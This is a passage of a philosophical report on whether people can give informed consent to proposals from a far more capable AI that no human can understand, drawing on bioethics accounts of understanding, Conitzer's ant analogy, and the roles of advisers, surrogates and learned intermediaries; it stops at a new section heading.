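# Informed Consent to Proposals That Humans Cannot Follow: Fiduciaries, Surrogates and Personal AI Advocates

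## Informed consent and the comprehension gap

Informed consent is permission that a person gives voluntarily, with adequate information and the capacity to decide. Surgeons ask for it before operating, and researchers before enrolling a volunteer in a trial. Ancient Hippocratic advice to physicians, by contrast, was to conceal most things from the patient. Medicine rested on trust in the doctor's judgement until the twentieth century, when consent became the core of bioethics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, made the subject's voluntary consent an absolute condition of research.

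The doctrine of informed consent assumes that the person seeking consent can explain the proposal and that the person giving it can understand the explanation. An AI system far more capable than any human might propose something that neither the person concerned nor anyone she could consult can understand. It is an open question whether she could still give informed consent if someone or something else understood the proposal for her. Medicine and law have older answers to parts of this question, because patients and clients have long depended on other people's understanding.

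### What consent does

Consent changes what other people may do, an effect philosophers sometimes call its moral "magic." A dentist who pulls a tooth violates the patient's rights unless the patient has consented. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Millum and Bromwich (2018) define valid consent to something as an act by which a person waives their right against it. The waiver is narrow. A patient who lets her doctor draw blood has not allowed the doctor to hug her or anyone else to put a needle in her arm. Consent also matters legally, and a doctor who treats a patient without it may be liable for negligence or battery.

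A person always consents to an act under some description of it. This rarely causes trouble between humans, because the person proposing the act, such as a doctor, can nearly always find a description that the other person can follow.

Most accounts of valid consent include capacity, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and authorization. *How to effectively obtain informed consent in trauma patients* defines capacity as the ability to understand the information relevant to a decision and to appreciate the foreseeable consequences of deciding or not deciding. Disclosure means that the person asking for consent describes the procedure, its purpose, its risks and likely benefits, and the alternatives. Understanding, according to *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, includes appreciating how the information applies to one's own situation.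 Voluntariness means that the person decides without being coerced or deceived. Authorization is the act of giving permission.

A patient can be given all the relevant information and still not understand it. Millum and Bromwich invent a patient, Miguel, who has advanced lung cancer and joins an early trial of an experimental vaccine. His oncologist gives him a full consent form, talks him through the main points and answers his questions. A week later she asks whether the risks worry him, and he is surprised to hear that there are any, because she is a doctor. Cases like his are the reason for the understanding requirement, which says that consent is valid only if the person understands certain things about what they are permitting. Philosophers disagree about which things those are.

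Even a system that reliably knew what was good for people would need their consent, because protecting health is not the only reason to ask for it. Medical ethics and law honour a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion on religious grounds, even though the patient may be injured or die as a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several further reasons for requiring consent, among them autonomy, ownership of one's body and freedom from another's arbitrary control, and finds difficulties with each of them. These reasons apply even when the treatment would work, so a system that accurately predicts Miguel will be glad of his vaccine still needs his permission to give it.

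In this report, the principal is the person whose decision it is and whose interests are at stake, and the proposer is the more capable system that asks for the principal's consent. An intermediary is any person, institution or AI system that explains the proposal to the principal, advises on it or decides for the principal. A fiduciary has discretionary power over another person's interests and must use it loyally and carefully for that person. A surrogate makes a medical decision for a patient who lacks capacity. A guardian has legal authority, usually from a court, to decide for someone else. An AI advocate is an AI system meant to act for one principal in dealings with other AI systems and institutions.

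### Three grades of gap

A comprehension gap is a difference in ability that stops one party from following what the other proposes, even after a sincere explanation. A doctor who obscures a proposal with Latin terms does not create such a gap, because the patient could follow it in plain words. Miguel does not face one either, because he was able to understand that the vaccine was risky, even though he didn't.

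The mildest form of the comprehension gap is a lack of time. The principal could follow the proposal after enough study, but may have to decide before then. A patient who must choose between two heart operations this week could perhaps learn the relevant cardiology in a few years.

In a specialist gap, only some experts could ever understand the proposal. An extreme example came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that four separate machine checks finished without an error. He is writing a guide for human readers with the help of AI systems, and its second version ran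 to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Number theorists may well come to understand the proof, but most other people never will, however much time they have.

The hardest form is a concept gap, where no human has the concepts that the proposal requires. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability (2025)*, a paper about reading the inner workings of neural networks, distinguishes the concepts a machine can use (C_M) from those humans can use (C_H). People could acquire some of the machine concepts they now lack (C_M \ C_H) through effort, translation or good explanation. The rest, which the paper calls alien concepts (C_A), cannot be translated into human terms,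 and a proposal that depends on one of them creates a concept gap. Nobody has shown that alien concepts exist, though *Xeno-Interpretability (2026)* treats theories that start from outside the human vocabulary as a real prospect for AI science.

What a person doesn't understand about a proposal matters more to consent than how much they don't understand. Mathematicians cannot yet follow the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but they can read the theorem, so they know exactly what has been established. Medical proposals similarly include both how a treatment works and what it will do to the patient. Patients often don't know how a treatment works, and this is mostly harmless to consent. As Millum and Bromwich point out, one could describe a blood draw at the level of molecules, in terms that neither doctor nor patient would understand, and the patient's permission would be no less valid.

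Ignorance of the effect is more serious, but it is also common in everyday life. Millum and Bromwich also imagine Ezra, who has never had sex and does not know what it will be like. They count his consent as valid because he understands how and where his partner proposes to touch him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses "transformative experiences", which change what people know or value so deeply that they cannot grasp the effect beforehand. Even then, they have a name for the experience and can usually ask others who have been through it. A person with a concept gap about an effect lacks even a description of it, and so has nothing to consent to.

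None of this makes the principal incompetent. *The Separate Grounds of Competence* (Bromwich and Millum, 2026) describes competence as two rights: a power to change what others may do to you, and a claim against their interfering with your decisions for your own good. People who lack competence lack these rights, so others may make certain decisions for them. Taken literally, a definition of capacity as the ability to understand the relevant information would mean that every human being lacked capacity once a proposal was strange enough, and somebody else would then decide for them just when a powerful system needed their consent. It seems better to say that the principal keeps her capacity but this particular proposal exceeds it, so nobody acquires authority over her merely because she cannot follow a machine.

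### The ants and the antifungal

No one can give an example of an idea that no human can have, so the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses an analogy in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He imagines that ants have aligned humans with ants' interests, so that humans do what the ants would want according to the ants' own concepts. He then writes a series of short memoirs by humans living under different versions of this arrangement.

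In one of them, a fungus infects the ant colonies. The humans are free to study the world and have identified the disease, but they may act on what they know only in ways the ants can recognize. So they turn infected ants away from the colony and keep healthy ones from going where the infected have been. They may not use an antifungal, because it is too far beyond any action an ant could understand. The fungus spreads and many colonies collapse.

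The rule confines the humans to recognizable actions to guard against surprises like the one in an earlier memoir. In that memoir, the humans can act freely and feel strong satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater. They end up breeding anteaters on farms that stretch to the horizon, releasing them next to the colonies and spearing them, usually before they have eaten many ants. The ants could not have foreseen this, and afterwards nobody could explain it to them. Restricting the humans to informing the ants does not help either. In the memoir where this is tried, the humans manage to convey where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease, and the ants are helpless against the fungus.

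Conitzer's subject is the alignment of AI with humanity, and his ants never consent to anything. His rule is nonetheless very close to a strict understanding requirement: do to me only what I can recognize. It carries the same cost, since it shuts out the antifungal along with the anteater farm. The analogy is too bleak in one respect. An ant has no idea that there is an antifungal it is not getting. A human principal can know that she is missing something, ask about it, and look for help, which is why intermediaries are worth considering at all. (One of the later memoirs has a council of humans work out what the ants would want if they understood, a problem familiar from surrogate decisions.)

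### How far human understanding can stretch

Concept gaps would matter little if AI never got far ahead of humans. Conitzer considers two reasons why it might not. The first is that human intelligence is already near a local maximum, so machines built on similar lines can go only slightly further. He finds this implausible given how recently humans appeared. He takes the second reason more seriously. Human understanding keeps growing through language and culture, with some help from AI, so a talented person after a lifetime of study, or a few generations working together, could learn whatever the machine knows about a given topic. This would be enough only if people could eventually learn everything significant, and Conitzer does not see how anyone could be confident of that. His evidence to the contrary is quantum physics, which still lacks a good intuitive interpretation a century after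 its discovery. This is rather weak support, because physicists calculate with quantum theory to great accuracy and teach it to undergraduates. They lack a satisfying picture of the theory, but hardly its concepts.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* presents a bold form of the opposing view, which it calls Explanatory Optimism. The idea, which comes from the physicist David Deutsch, is that some minds may be universal explainers, able to understand anything that another mind of the same class understands, just as any general-purpose computer can in principle simulate any other. The strong version holds that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of such an intelligence, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory; the weak version holds that they can understand most of it. The paper offers this as a conjecture, without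 arguing that it is true or defining the classes of mind.

Some evidence supports the optimists. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, and taught them to four grandmasters, each a world champion of some kind. The grandmasters were able to learn the concepts, alien as they were. However, the researchers had looked for teachable concepts and chosen some of the world's best players as pupils, so the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's play is impossible for humans to learn. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen as machines become more capable. They want humans to coin new words for machine concepts, but warn that a word lets people refer to something before they understand it.

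Even if the optimists are right that humanity will eventually close the comprehension gap, an individual principal may gain little. A patient who must decide this year whether to consent cannot use an explanation that humanity would need three generations to absorb.

### The case of Ines

We can test the different kinds of intermediary on one hypothetical case. Ines is 58 and has full decision-making capacity. An AI system far more capable than any human offers her a single treatment that would alter her immune system. The system tells her that 97 in 100 people who take the treatment gain about twenty healthy years and 3 in 100 die within a year. It also tells her that the treatment causes another lasting change, which fits no human concept. It has sincerely tried to explain this change and failed.

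The odds in this example are deliberately good. Among 100 people like Ines, 97 gain a total of about 1,940 years. If the other three would otherwise have lived another 25 or 30 years, they lose a total of 75 to 90 years. Many people accept worse odds from a surgeon, and Ines can easily understand these, although she has only the proposer's word that the figures are right. She may not be able to understand how the treatment acts on her immune system, even if a few immunologists can. That is a specialist gap about a mechanism, which patients live with all the time.

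The further change is an effect that Ines lacks the concepts to understand, so it is a concept gap. The proposer could name it, and Ines could write on a form that she accepts it, but she would not learn from the name how she will be different. She cannot say whether the change is large or trivial by her own standards, or whether it affects anything she cares about. The other elements of consent seem to be in place: she has capacity, nobody is threatening or deceiving her, the proposer has disclosed everything it can put into words, and she can sign.

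She is also free to refuse without understanding anything more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person's refusal of an intervention in their body is often valid even when they lack the information to consent to it. If valid consent requires Ines to understand the further change, she can only refuse, and she would probably lose twenty healthy years by doing so.

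## How much a person must understand for consent to be valid

One argument appears to show that Ines cannot consent to the further change the proposer would make in her. Valid consent requires a person to understand certain facts about what she permits. Ines cannot understand them, so her consent is invalid, however willingly she signs.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but people mean very different things by X. On one definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consent is fully informed only if the person fully understands everything the other party has disclosed. By that standard, almost nobody has ever consented to anything complicated. But X must include something, because a patient who says yes after mishearing a request to draw his blood as a question about the traffic has not consented to the blood draw. X lies somewhere between these extremes, and whether Ines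 can consent depends on how much understanding it requires.

In *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, Bromwich and Millum (2013) propose two tests for any account of what a person must understand to give valid consent. The account must leave valid consent possible, and anyone who adds a required fact must explain why ignorance of it would make consent invalid.

### What trial participants understand

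Codes of research ethics require participants to understand a great deal. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences lists 26 items that researchers must tell every participant, plus nine more for particular kinds of study, and makes researchers responsible for ensuring that participants adequately understand them. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (2021), call this the standard view, on which participants must understand whatever researchers must disclose. On their charitable reading of it, adequate understanding of risk, for instance, might mean knowing roughly how likely and how bad the most common and most serious harms are.

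Many participants do not get even that far. Millum and Bromwich cite a 2001 survey by Steven Joffe and colleagues of American cancer patients who had joined clinical trials:

| What the patients got wrong | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Agreed that the trial treatment was already proven to be the best for their cancer | 29% |
| Were unsure whether it was | 40% |
| Failed to recognize that the trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment | 64% |

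These patients had the capacity to decide, but many probably had the therapeutic misconception, the mistaken belief that research procedures are care chosen to benefit the patient.

If the standard view is right, a great deal of medical research goes ahead without valid consent. Bromwich (2014) argues that anyone who thinks many of these trials are still ethical has to revisit the standard view. The lack of much outcry over such research is weak evidence against the view, since researchers have their own reasons to keep trials running. A 2019 study by Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt, which Millum and Bromwich also describe, is stronger evidence. Beskow and Weinfurt asked a panel of experts to agree on the facts that people must understand before giving samples to a biobank. They then showed the panel that a third of potential participants still missed some of those facts after a review and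 a second test. On several items, more than 30% of the experts were unwilling to exclude the people who had failed, even though the panel had just set the standard.

### Consent as an exercise of autonomy

The philosophers Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp defend a demanding standard of understanding. They regard consent as autonomous authorization. As Dougherty explains in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), on this view a person can autonomously authorize an act only if she understands its nature, purpose, risks and benefits, and the alternatives to it. The understanding can come from any source, so a cardiologist who needs a heart operation may already have most of it. *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs and Ignorance* presents the same reasoning: a person who decides in ignorance of relevant facts leaves the result to chance, and to that extent does not direct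 her own life.

Faden and Beauchamp think a person must understand the facts that would sway their decision, while David Wendler and Christine Grady think they must understand the facts that affect their interests. Millum and Bromwich object to both views with a variation on the case of Miguel, the cancer patient who joins a vaccine trial. Suppose the vaccine has risks A, B, C and D, but researchers have discovered only A and B. His doctor tells him about A and B and warns him that there may be others. C and D affect his interests and might well change his mind, so his consent is invalid on either view. By the same reasoning, nobody could validly consent to an experimental drug.

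One could restrict X to the relevant facts that the doctor knows. This gives the right answer about Miguel, but it is hard to explain why the doctor's knowledge should matter. If understanding is meant to let Miguel protect his interests, he can't protect them any better just because his doctor doesn't know the facts either.

Another revision, which matters more for Ines, would require a person to understand only the relevant information that she is able to understand, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Ines would meet this standard easily, because the further change is beyond her. Millum and Bromwich reject this version because it makes consent depend on accidents. If an acquaintance of Miguel's had just read an unpublished study that reveals risk C, Miguel could now learn of it, so his consent would become invalid even though neither he nor his doctor knew anything new.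 A more basic problem is that the standard would fall as proposals became harder to follow, until a wholly incomprehensible proposal required no understanding at all. The requirement would then no longer protect people in the cases where they most needed it.

### Consent as communication

Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argue that consent in medicine serves mainly to waive particular rights, such as the right not to have your body cut into, rather than to exercise autonomy. Waiving a right in someone's favour requires communication, and on their account communication succeeds only when the person understands what the other party had to disclose. They reach much the same conclusion as Faden and Beauchamp by a different route.

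Both theories imply that invalid consent is common in medicine, as Dougherty points out. They also imply that Ines cannot consent, regardless of sincerity. She does not understand the nature of the further change, so she cannot autonomously authorize it, and the proposer has failed to communicate it.

### A basic description

Gopal Sreenivasan thinks valid consent requires much less understanding. A participant must grasp what it means to consent and have a basic description of what she will undergo, such as a series of injections. Researchers must still take reasonable steps to explain the rest, but her consent can be valid even if she doesn't understand the explanation. He argues that the purpose of understanding is to protect people's interests, which other people can sometimes do instead. If reliable independent reviewers find that a trial's direct benefits to participants justify its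 risks, joining is in the participants' clinical interests even if they don't understand the trial. He sees no reason to treat consent given without understanding differently from refusal given without understanding.

This looks promising for Ines, whose odds are excellent. But Sreenivasan relies on reviewers who can assess the risks, and no human committee could assess the further change. (Whether another party's understanding can stand in for the principal's is a question about reliance on advisers.)

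Tom Walker holds that a patient must understand the procedure under every description that makes it wrong to perform without specific consent. A surgeon who plans to remove a kidney must ensure that the patient knows this, because "removing your kidney" is such a description, while "using a size 10 blade" presumably is not. The rule works when both sides can understand the relevant descriptions. For Ines, these might include a description of the further change that can be stated only in the proposer's concepts, and no human could tell whether they did.

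Millum and Bromwich offer the most developed account of this kind. On their view, a person must understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. They derive these requirements from what it takes to consent at all. Someone who doesn't know that a signature signifies agreement has not agreed by signing. But a person can agree to an injection without knowing its risks, just as she can lend a friend her car without asking what the friend wants it for.

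Miguel's consent can therefore be valid even though he did not know that the vaccine was risky, and so can the consent of most of the patients in Joffe's survey. Millum and Bromwich think the number of research participants whose consent is invalid may be quite small.

Bromwich and Millum still think doctors must not withhold risks. If Miguel's doctor knew about risk C and didn't mention it, they argue, Miguel's consent would be invalid because of the inadequate disclosure. By choosing what Miguel can consider, the doctor takes control of a decision that belongs to Miguel. Something like this happened in 1963, when researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients. The physician who obtained most of the consents described the injection as a skin test for immunity, and no one told the patients that the cells were cancerous.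 Bromwich and Millum contrast these patients with Dawn, an invented asthma patient who gets bored with a clear consent form after two minutes and signs up for the study anyway. Her consent may still be valid because she had a fair opportunity to understand.

Ines falls between these cases. The proposer has hidden nothing from her, yet she has had no real opportunity to understand the further change, because no explanation of it would work. The proposer also decides how to present what it cannot explain. It could mention "another lasting change" in passing or dwell on it as something grave, and either could settle her decision. So even a proposer that honestly fails to explain the change keeps some of the control that Bromwich and Millum worry about.

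### Consenting without the concept

A person can sometimes consent to something without having a concept of it. Millum and Bromwich illustrate this with a patient, Vincent, whose doctor wants to take a muscle sample from his arm. She asks whether she may insert a needle, and he agrees, picturing the thin needle used for drawing blood. She means a gun needle, which is much wider and which he has never heard of.

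What Vincent has permitted depends on what the two of them communicated. If he took "needle" to mean any medical needle, he has consented to the gun needle, because it is one. If he thought she meant only the thin kind and she meant the gun needle, communication failed and he has consented to nothing. In general, the permission extends to the most specific category that both of them had in mind. Vincent needs to have only the broader category in mind, and his consent is valid even if he is surprised by what belongs to it.

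Ines also has a broader category. She knows what a lasting change to a person is, and the proposer could ask her permission for one. But ordinary requests rely on shared background to limit what broad words cover. Patients and nurses both know what normally happens in a clinic, so Vincent's consent to a needle does not cover a gramophone needle, and a nurse who has permission to "draw blood" may not take two pints. Ines and the proposer share no such background about changes that fit no human concept. If she agrees to "another lasting change", she either permits any lasting change at all or, if her words carry their usual limits, probably does not permit the proposed one.

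Hodges (2020), in *Consent and Concepts*, gives another reason why a person may not know exactly what she has consented to. He argues that people always consent to one thing *rather than* certain others, even when they don't mention the others. The conversation helps determine what those alternatives are. Suppose a doctor offers John, who has cancer, a choice between painful radiation and no treatment, and John agrees to radiation. Later he learns that surgery would have worked as well and hurt far less. Asked whether he consented to radiation, he could reasonably say yes or no. On Hodges's account, he consented to radiation rather than nothing, but not to radiation rather than surgery.

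Ines can choose only between the treatment and nothing, so at most she consents to the treatment rather than nothing. If the proposer could have offered a version without the further change, which would give her fifteen healthy years instead of twenty, she has not consented to the change over that version. The proposer should have told her about it even though she may never understand the change, because she could easily understand that the other version exists and how many years it would give her.

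Hodges also sketches a rule that consent covers any outcome sufficiently similar to the one the person agreed to, and more similar to it than to any of the alternatives. Consent to a caress covers a clumsy one that becomes a scratch, but not a punch. He offers the rule only as an illustration, and all his examples concern things that people can describe. The rule is hard to apply to Ines because neither she nor any other human can judge whether the further change resembles the treatment she has in mind. The proposer would end up deciding how much she had permitted.

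### Dougherty's two kinds of understanding

Dougherty divides the understanding that valid consent might require into two parts. Description understanding is a rudimentary grasp of the act itself, such as knowing that the doctor will take cells from your stomach. Context understanding covers the act's purpose, risks and benefits, and similar facts about the alternatives. Sreenivasan, Walker, and Millum and Bromwich require only description understanding, while Faden and Beauchamp require both, as do Manson and O'Neill. Dougherty is more confident that consent requires context understanding than that it requires description understanding, which is almost the reverse of the usual position.

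Dougherty begins with what the person asking for consent owes the person giving it. In his example, a researcher in 1900 gives a patient a radium enema. Nobody knows yet that radioactivity is dangerous, and the researcher discloses every risk he is aware of. In 2000 another researcher gives the same enema, knows the danger, and doesn't disclose it. Neither patient knows of the danger, but only the patient in 2000 can complain that the researcher failed to put him in a good enough position to decide. Dougherty holds that such a failure invalidates consent when it explains why the person agreed. The duty is only to take reasonable steps, so it cannot include disclosing dangers that nobody has discovered yet.

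The proposer in Ines's case is like the researcher of 2000 in what it knows, but like the researcher of 1900, it has told her everything it can. It has probably done its duty, but this doesn't settle whether her consent is valid, as another of Dougherty's cases shows.

Mortar fire has trapped a refugee in a damaged shelter. A medic could pull him out at once, with a 50% risk of paralysis. Waiting for engineers would make the rescue safe, but the shelter has a 10% chance of collapsing first and killing him. Propping up the shelter with a beam would crush his foot. The two share no language. The medic can convey only the option of moving him, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up.

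Dougherty argues that the thumbs-up is not valid consent, even though the medic has taken every reasonable step, because the refugee knows nothing of the risk of paralysis or of the other options. A person must reach some level of understanding, whether or not anybody can help her reach it. His reason is that consent protects people from what others might do to them, and also lets them relax that protection for the sake of something valuable. A standard that is too low leaves them exposed, while one that is too high keeps them from valuable dealings with others.

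I find this more convincing than the accounts that ask only for a basic description. The refugee knows that he is agreeing and what the medic is about to do, so he satisfies all three of Millum and Bromwich's conditions, and the medic has not tried to control him. Yet if the rescue paralysed him, the medic could hardly defend it by pointing to the thumbs-up. Millum and Bromwich could reply that doctors have a separate duty to help people make good decisions. They imagine Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains a risky brain implant, and they agree that because of this duty it may be wrong to enrol him even if his consent is valid. On either account, the refugee's agreement does not by itself settle whether the medic may go ahead.

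On Dougherty's view, whether each of Joffe's patients gave valid consent depends on which facts they missed. The most troubling cases are the 64% who did not recognize the added risks, at least in trials where those risks were serious. Not knowing a study's purpose or minor side effects need not invalidate consent.

### Agreeing to a surprise

Dougherty doubts that valid consent requires understanding a basic description of the act, because people may be able to consent to surprises. In one example, Taylor asks to surprise Cameron with an act that Taylor doesn't name, and Cameron agrees, apparently without any idea of what it will be. If Cameron's consent is valid, a person can permit an act without knowing a basic description of it, and perhaps Ines can too.

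A natural reply is that Cameron, in agreeing to a surprise, has a rough idea of what Taylor might do. Cameron has permitted any of the acts that the word "surprise" would normally suggest, and could fairly object if the surprise turned out to be a punch. Dougherty tests this reply with a case outside that range, in which Taylor strokes a tendon in Cameron's forearm so that the fingers curl up by themselves, something Cameron never knew was possible. Some people will feel that Cameron still consented. Others can say that consent to something so new is impossible, but that Taylor may go ahead because Cameron wants a new experience. Dougherty leans towards requiring a basic description but considers the question finely balanced.

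The tendon case supports Ines's consent less than it seems to. The sensation lasts a moment, does no harm, and takes one sentence to describe to anyone who asks. Cameron also knows roughly how far a friend would go. The change in Ines would be permanent, and she cannot tell whether it is closer to the curled fingers or to the punch. She wants twenty healthy years, not a surprise, and the further change comes with them.

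### Accepting a risk one cannot picture

Dougherty's Assumed Risk Principle is more useful to her. If the person asking for consent has done their duty to explain a fact, and she has tried and failed to understand it, she can accept the risks that come with her ignorance and still give valid consent. This holds for some facts, but not all.

It may seem impossible to accept a risk without understanding it. A novice diver who doesn't know that water pressure rises with depth cannot knowingly accept the dangers of pressure. The law has a similar requirement. LSU Law's *The Commonsense Approach* describes informed consent as a special case of assuming a risk, which requires that the person know the risk and take it on voluntarily, and that public policy allow it.

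Dougherty answers that a person can know about a risk in different ways. A patient may not understand what a side effect is but still know that it exists, how likely it is and roughly how bad it would be. For example, a surgeon can tell her that an operation has a large chance of minor side effects without conveying what they are. This may be enough for her to take responsibility for not knowing more. But she cannot take responsibility for not knowing whether major risks exist or how large they are, which is why the refugee's thumbs-up is not valid consent.

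Ines can accept the 3% chance of dying, since she knows what death is and how likely it is. She can also accept not knowing how the treatment acts on her immune system. She knows that the further change exists and, let us suppose, that it is certain to happen. But she has no sense of how good or bad it would be for her, so the principle doesn't cover it as the case stands. Giving her that sense would take less than a full understanding of the change's nature, and might be easier.

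She might need to know little about the further change to decide. If she would otherwise live another 30 years, the treatment gains her about 18.5 healthy years on average, after allowing for the risk of death but not for the change. Suppose that living with the change would be as bad for her as losing *c* healthy years. Only the 97% who survive live with it for long, so the treatment is still worthwhile on average if 0.97*c* is below 18.5, which means *c* is below about 19. She can use this figure without knowing what the change is, as long as she knows how bad it could be at most. If she knew that it was no worse than losing two years, she could weigh it much as she weighs the risk of death.

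A ceiling of this kind depends on measuring the change by Ines's own values, but she has no opinion about something she cannot conceive of. The proposer might predict how she will rate her life afterwards, but the change could affect the rating. A treatment that left people content with anything would be rated highly even if it harmed them. The proposer would do better to report the consequences that can be described in human concepts. Ines can ask whether she will be in pain, whether she will still love her children and care about her work, and whether anyone could reverse the change. Each answer would leave less that she does not understand. If the answers covered everything she cares about, her ignorance of the rest would be about as harmless as a patient's ignorance of the molecular details of a blood draw. If the proposer could not answer even these questions, Ines would have good reason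 to refuse.

### Irreducible ignorance

Some philosophers argue that transformative treatments already put patients in Ines's position, where no amount of explanation removes their ignorance, and that informed consent is therefore impossible. Villiger (2024), in *Informed Consent Under Ignorance*, examines how ignorance is supposed to prevent consent and which treatments it would affect. He says the argument would be a major problem for informed consent if it succeeded, but finds it unconvincing on both empirical and theoretical grounds. Fyfe and Lanphier (2025), in *Autonomy Under Ignorance*, respond to Villiger and discuss how both the patient's knowledge and the patient as a person change.

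Even if Villiger is right about medicine, his conclusion does not automatically apply to Ines. Philosophers have a strong reason to resist any X that would make ordinary consent impossible, and this is the first of Bromwich and Millum's two tests. An X high enough to exclude a change that fits no human concept would pass that test, because no doctor has ever proposed such a change and so no patient's past consent would become invalid. Asking an earlier patient, the usual remedy for a transformative experience, might not help Ines either. That patient might have experienced the further change and still be unable to describe it in words Ines could follow.

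The impossibility argument therefore holds only when a person cannot understand something that valid consent requires them to understand. Most of these theories do not require a person to understand how a proposal works, so failing to understand the mechanism does not invalidate consent under them. On the demanding theories, consent is invalid if the person does not understand an effect, and on Dougherty's, it is invalid if they cannot tell even roughly how large the effect is. The theories that require only a basic description do not settle whether "another lasting change" describes anything definite enough to consent to.

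### When valid consent is impossible

Even if Ines cannot validly consent, the proposer may not have to leave her alone. On Dougherty's view, the medic cannot simply default to leaving the refugee where he is, because doing nothing could kill him. The medic must do what is in the refugee's best interests, which include his preferences and values. A thumbs-down from the refugee could still make it harder to justify moving him, even though a thumbs-up does not justify it, because a person needs to understand less to refuse than to consent.

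This reasoning could both protect Ines and take the decision away from her. A demanding X stops the proposer from relying on a signature that means little. But if her agreement counts for nothing, the decision may pass to whoever can judge her best interests, and only the proposer understands the whole treatment. The harder its proposals are to understand, the more often it could claim the right to decide.

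Two facts about Ines rule out that step. She can refuse, and nobody may treat a competent adult against her will just because the odds are good. She also has time to look for someone who understands the treatment better than she does before she answers, whereas the medic had to act before the shelter collapsed and could not send for an interpreter.

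## Consenting on the advice of someone who understands

Suppose Ines finds an adviser, a second AI system that can follow the proposer's account of the further change, and it recommends the treatment. She understands the change no better than before, but the recommendation may still help, depending on how she uses it and whether she has good reason to trust it.

### Four ways to rely on someone else

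A patient facing a hernia operation may tell her surgeon she would rather not hear about complications. She has waived information, but she still makes the decision. If she hears about the complications but cannot weigh them, and does what her family doctor recommends, she has followed advice. If she tells the surgeon to choose the technique once he has seen the hernia, she has delegated one decision. If she signs a power of attorney that lets her daughter manage all her money, she has handed over a whole class of decisions, most of which nobody has thought of yet.

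| Act | Who decides | What the principal must still understand |
|---|---|---|
| Waiving information | The principal | The procedure in outline, that there is more to know, that it might be serious, and that she may ask for it or refuse |
| Following advice | The principal | What she is agreeing to, which of her questions the advice answers, and that she may ignore it |
| Delegating one decision | The adviser | Which decision it is, what range of outcomes she is allowing, and how long she has to change her mind |
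| Handing over a class of decisions | The adviser, repeatedly | Where the class ends, that it will include choices she did not foresee, and how she can check on the adviser and end the arrangement |

As the principal hands over more, she needs to understand less about any particular proposal and more about the party she relies on.

Waiving information doesn't help Ines, because nobody can describe the further change to her. A patient who waives information gives up something her surgeon could have told her.

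Following advice is more promising. On Dougherty's view, Ines could accept the further change without being able to picture it, as long as she knew roughly how bad it would be. An adviser that understood both the change and her values might tell her that it would be no worse for her than losing two healthy years, far fewer than the 19 or so at which the treatment stops being worthwhile on average. If she was justified in believing this advice, it would supply what her consent lacked without teaching her the concept.

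Delegation seems to avoid the problem. Ines cannot describe the further change, but she can describe letting the adviser choose between the treatment and nothing. She has the right to decide what happens to her body, which answers the objection that she cannot pass on a power to consent that she does not have. She lacks the understanding to exercise that right well, and this is a common reason for appointing an agent. Someone who knows nothing about paintings can let an auction house decide what price to accept for one they own.

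Delegation is harder for Ines than for a seller, who knows that the worst result is a low price. Ines and her adviser share no background that would limit what "whatever you think best" could lead to. She would have to set limits in her own terms, for example by ruling out any change that would stop her loving her children. Delegating therefore requires about as much understanding from her as following advice does, and she gives up the chance to hear the recommendation and refuse it.

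Handing over all such decisions is riskier still, because mistakes accumulate. If an adviser is wrong in 1% of decisions and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in fifty decisions is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. An early mistake could also prevent Ines from noticing later ones. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that people may not foresee the drawbacks of a change to their own motives, and that the change may then stop them from wanting to reverse it. If the treatment changed Ines in this way, she might no longer want to dismiss the adviser, even though she still had the legal right to.

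### The prescribing doctor

Law and medicine already place advisers between parties with unequal knowledge. Under the learned intermediary doctrine in American law, the manufacturer of a prescription drug or medical device must warn the doctor about its risks but usually does not have to warn the patient. In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, a 2024 case about a device for electroconvulsive therapy, the California Supreme Court said the main reason for the doctrine is that doctors are better placed than patients to understand the risks and benefits of such products.

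According to Winston & Strawn's *New Theory for Establishing Causation Under California’s Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2024), the doctor uses her training to select and explain the information that a particular patient needs to make an informed choice. The patient or an insurer normally pays her for this advice. The manufacturer does not, although many manufacturers pay doctors for talks and consulting.

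The doctor depends on the manufacturer for much of what she knows, so her advice can fail if the company tells her too little. *Himes* concerned what a patient must prove when that happens. Boranian, a lawyer who writes about drug and device litigation, explains that it can be enough to show that the doctor would have passed on a stronger warning, even if she would still have prescribed the treatment. The patient must also produce evidence that an objectively prudent person would have refused the treatment after hearing that warning. This requirement is likely to limit the ruling's effect, according to Pharmaceutical Online (2024).

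The ruling treats the doctor as an adviser whose patient might have decided differently. If only the prescription mattered, the doctor would in effect be the one consenting. The ruling also shows that Ines's position is weaker if her adviser learns about the treatment from the proposer, because the adviser's agreement that 3 in 100 people die within a year then adds little to the proposer's statement.

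### The wife's solicitor

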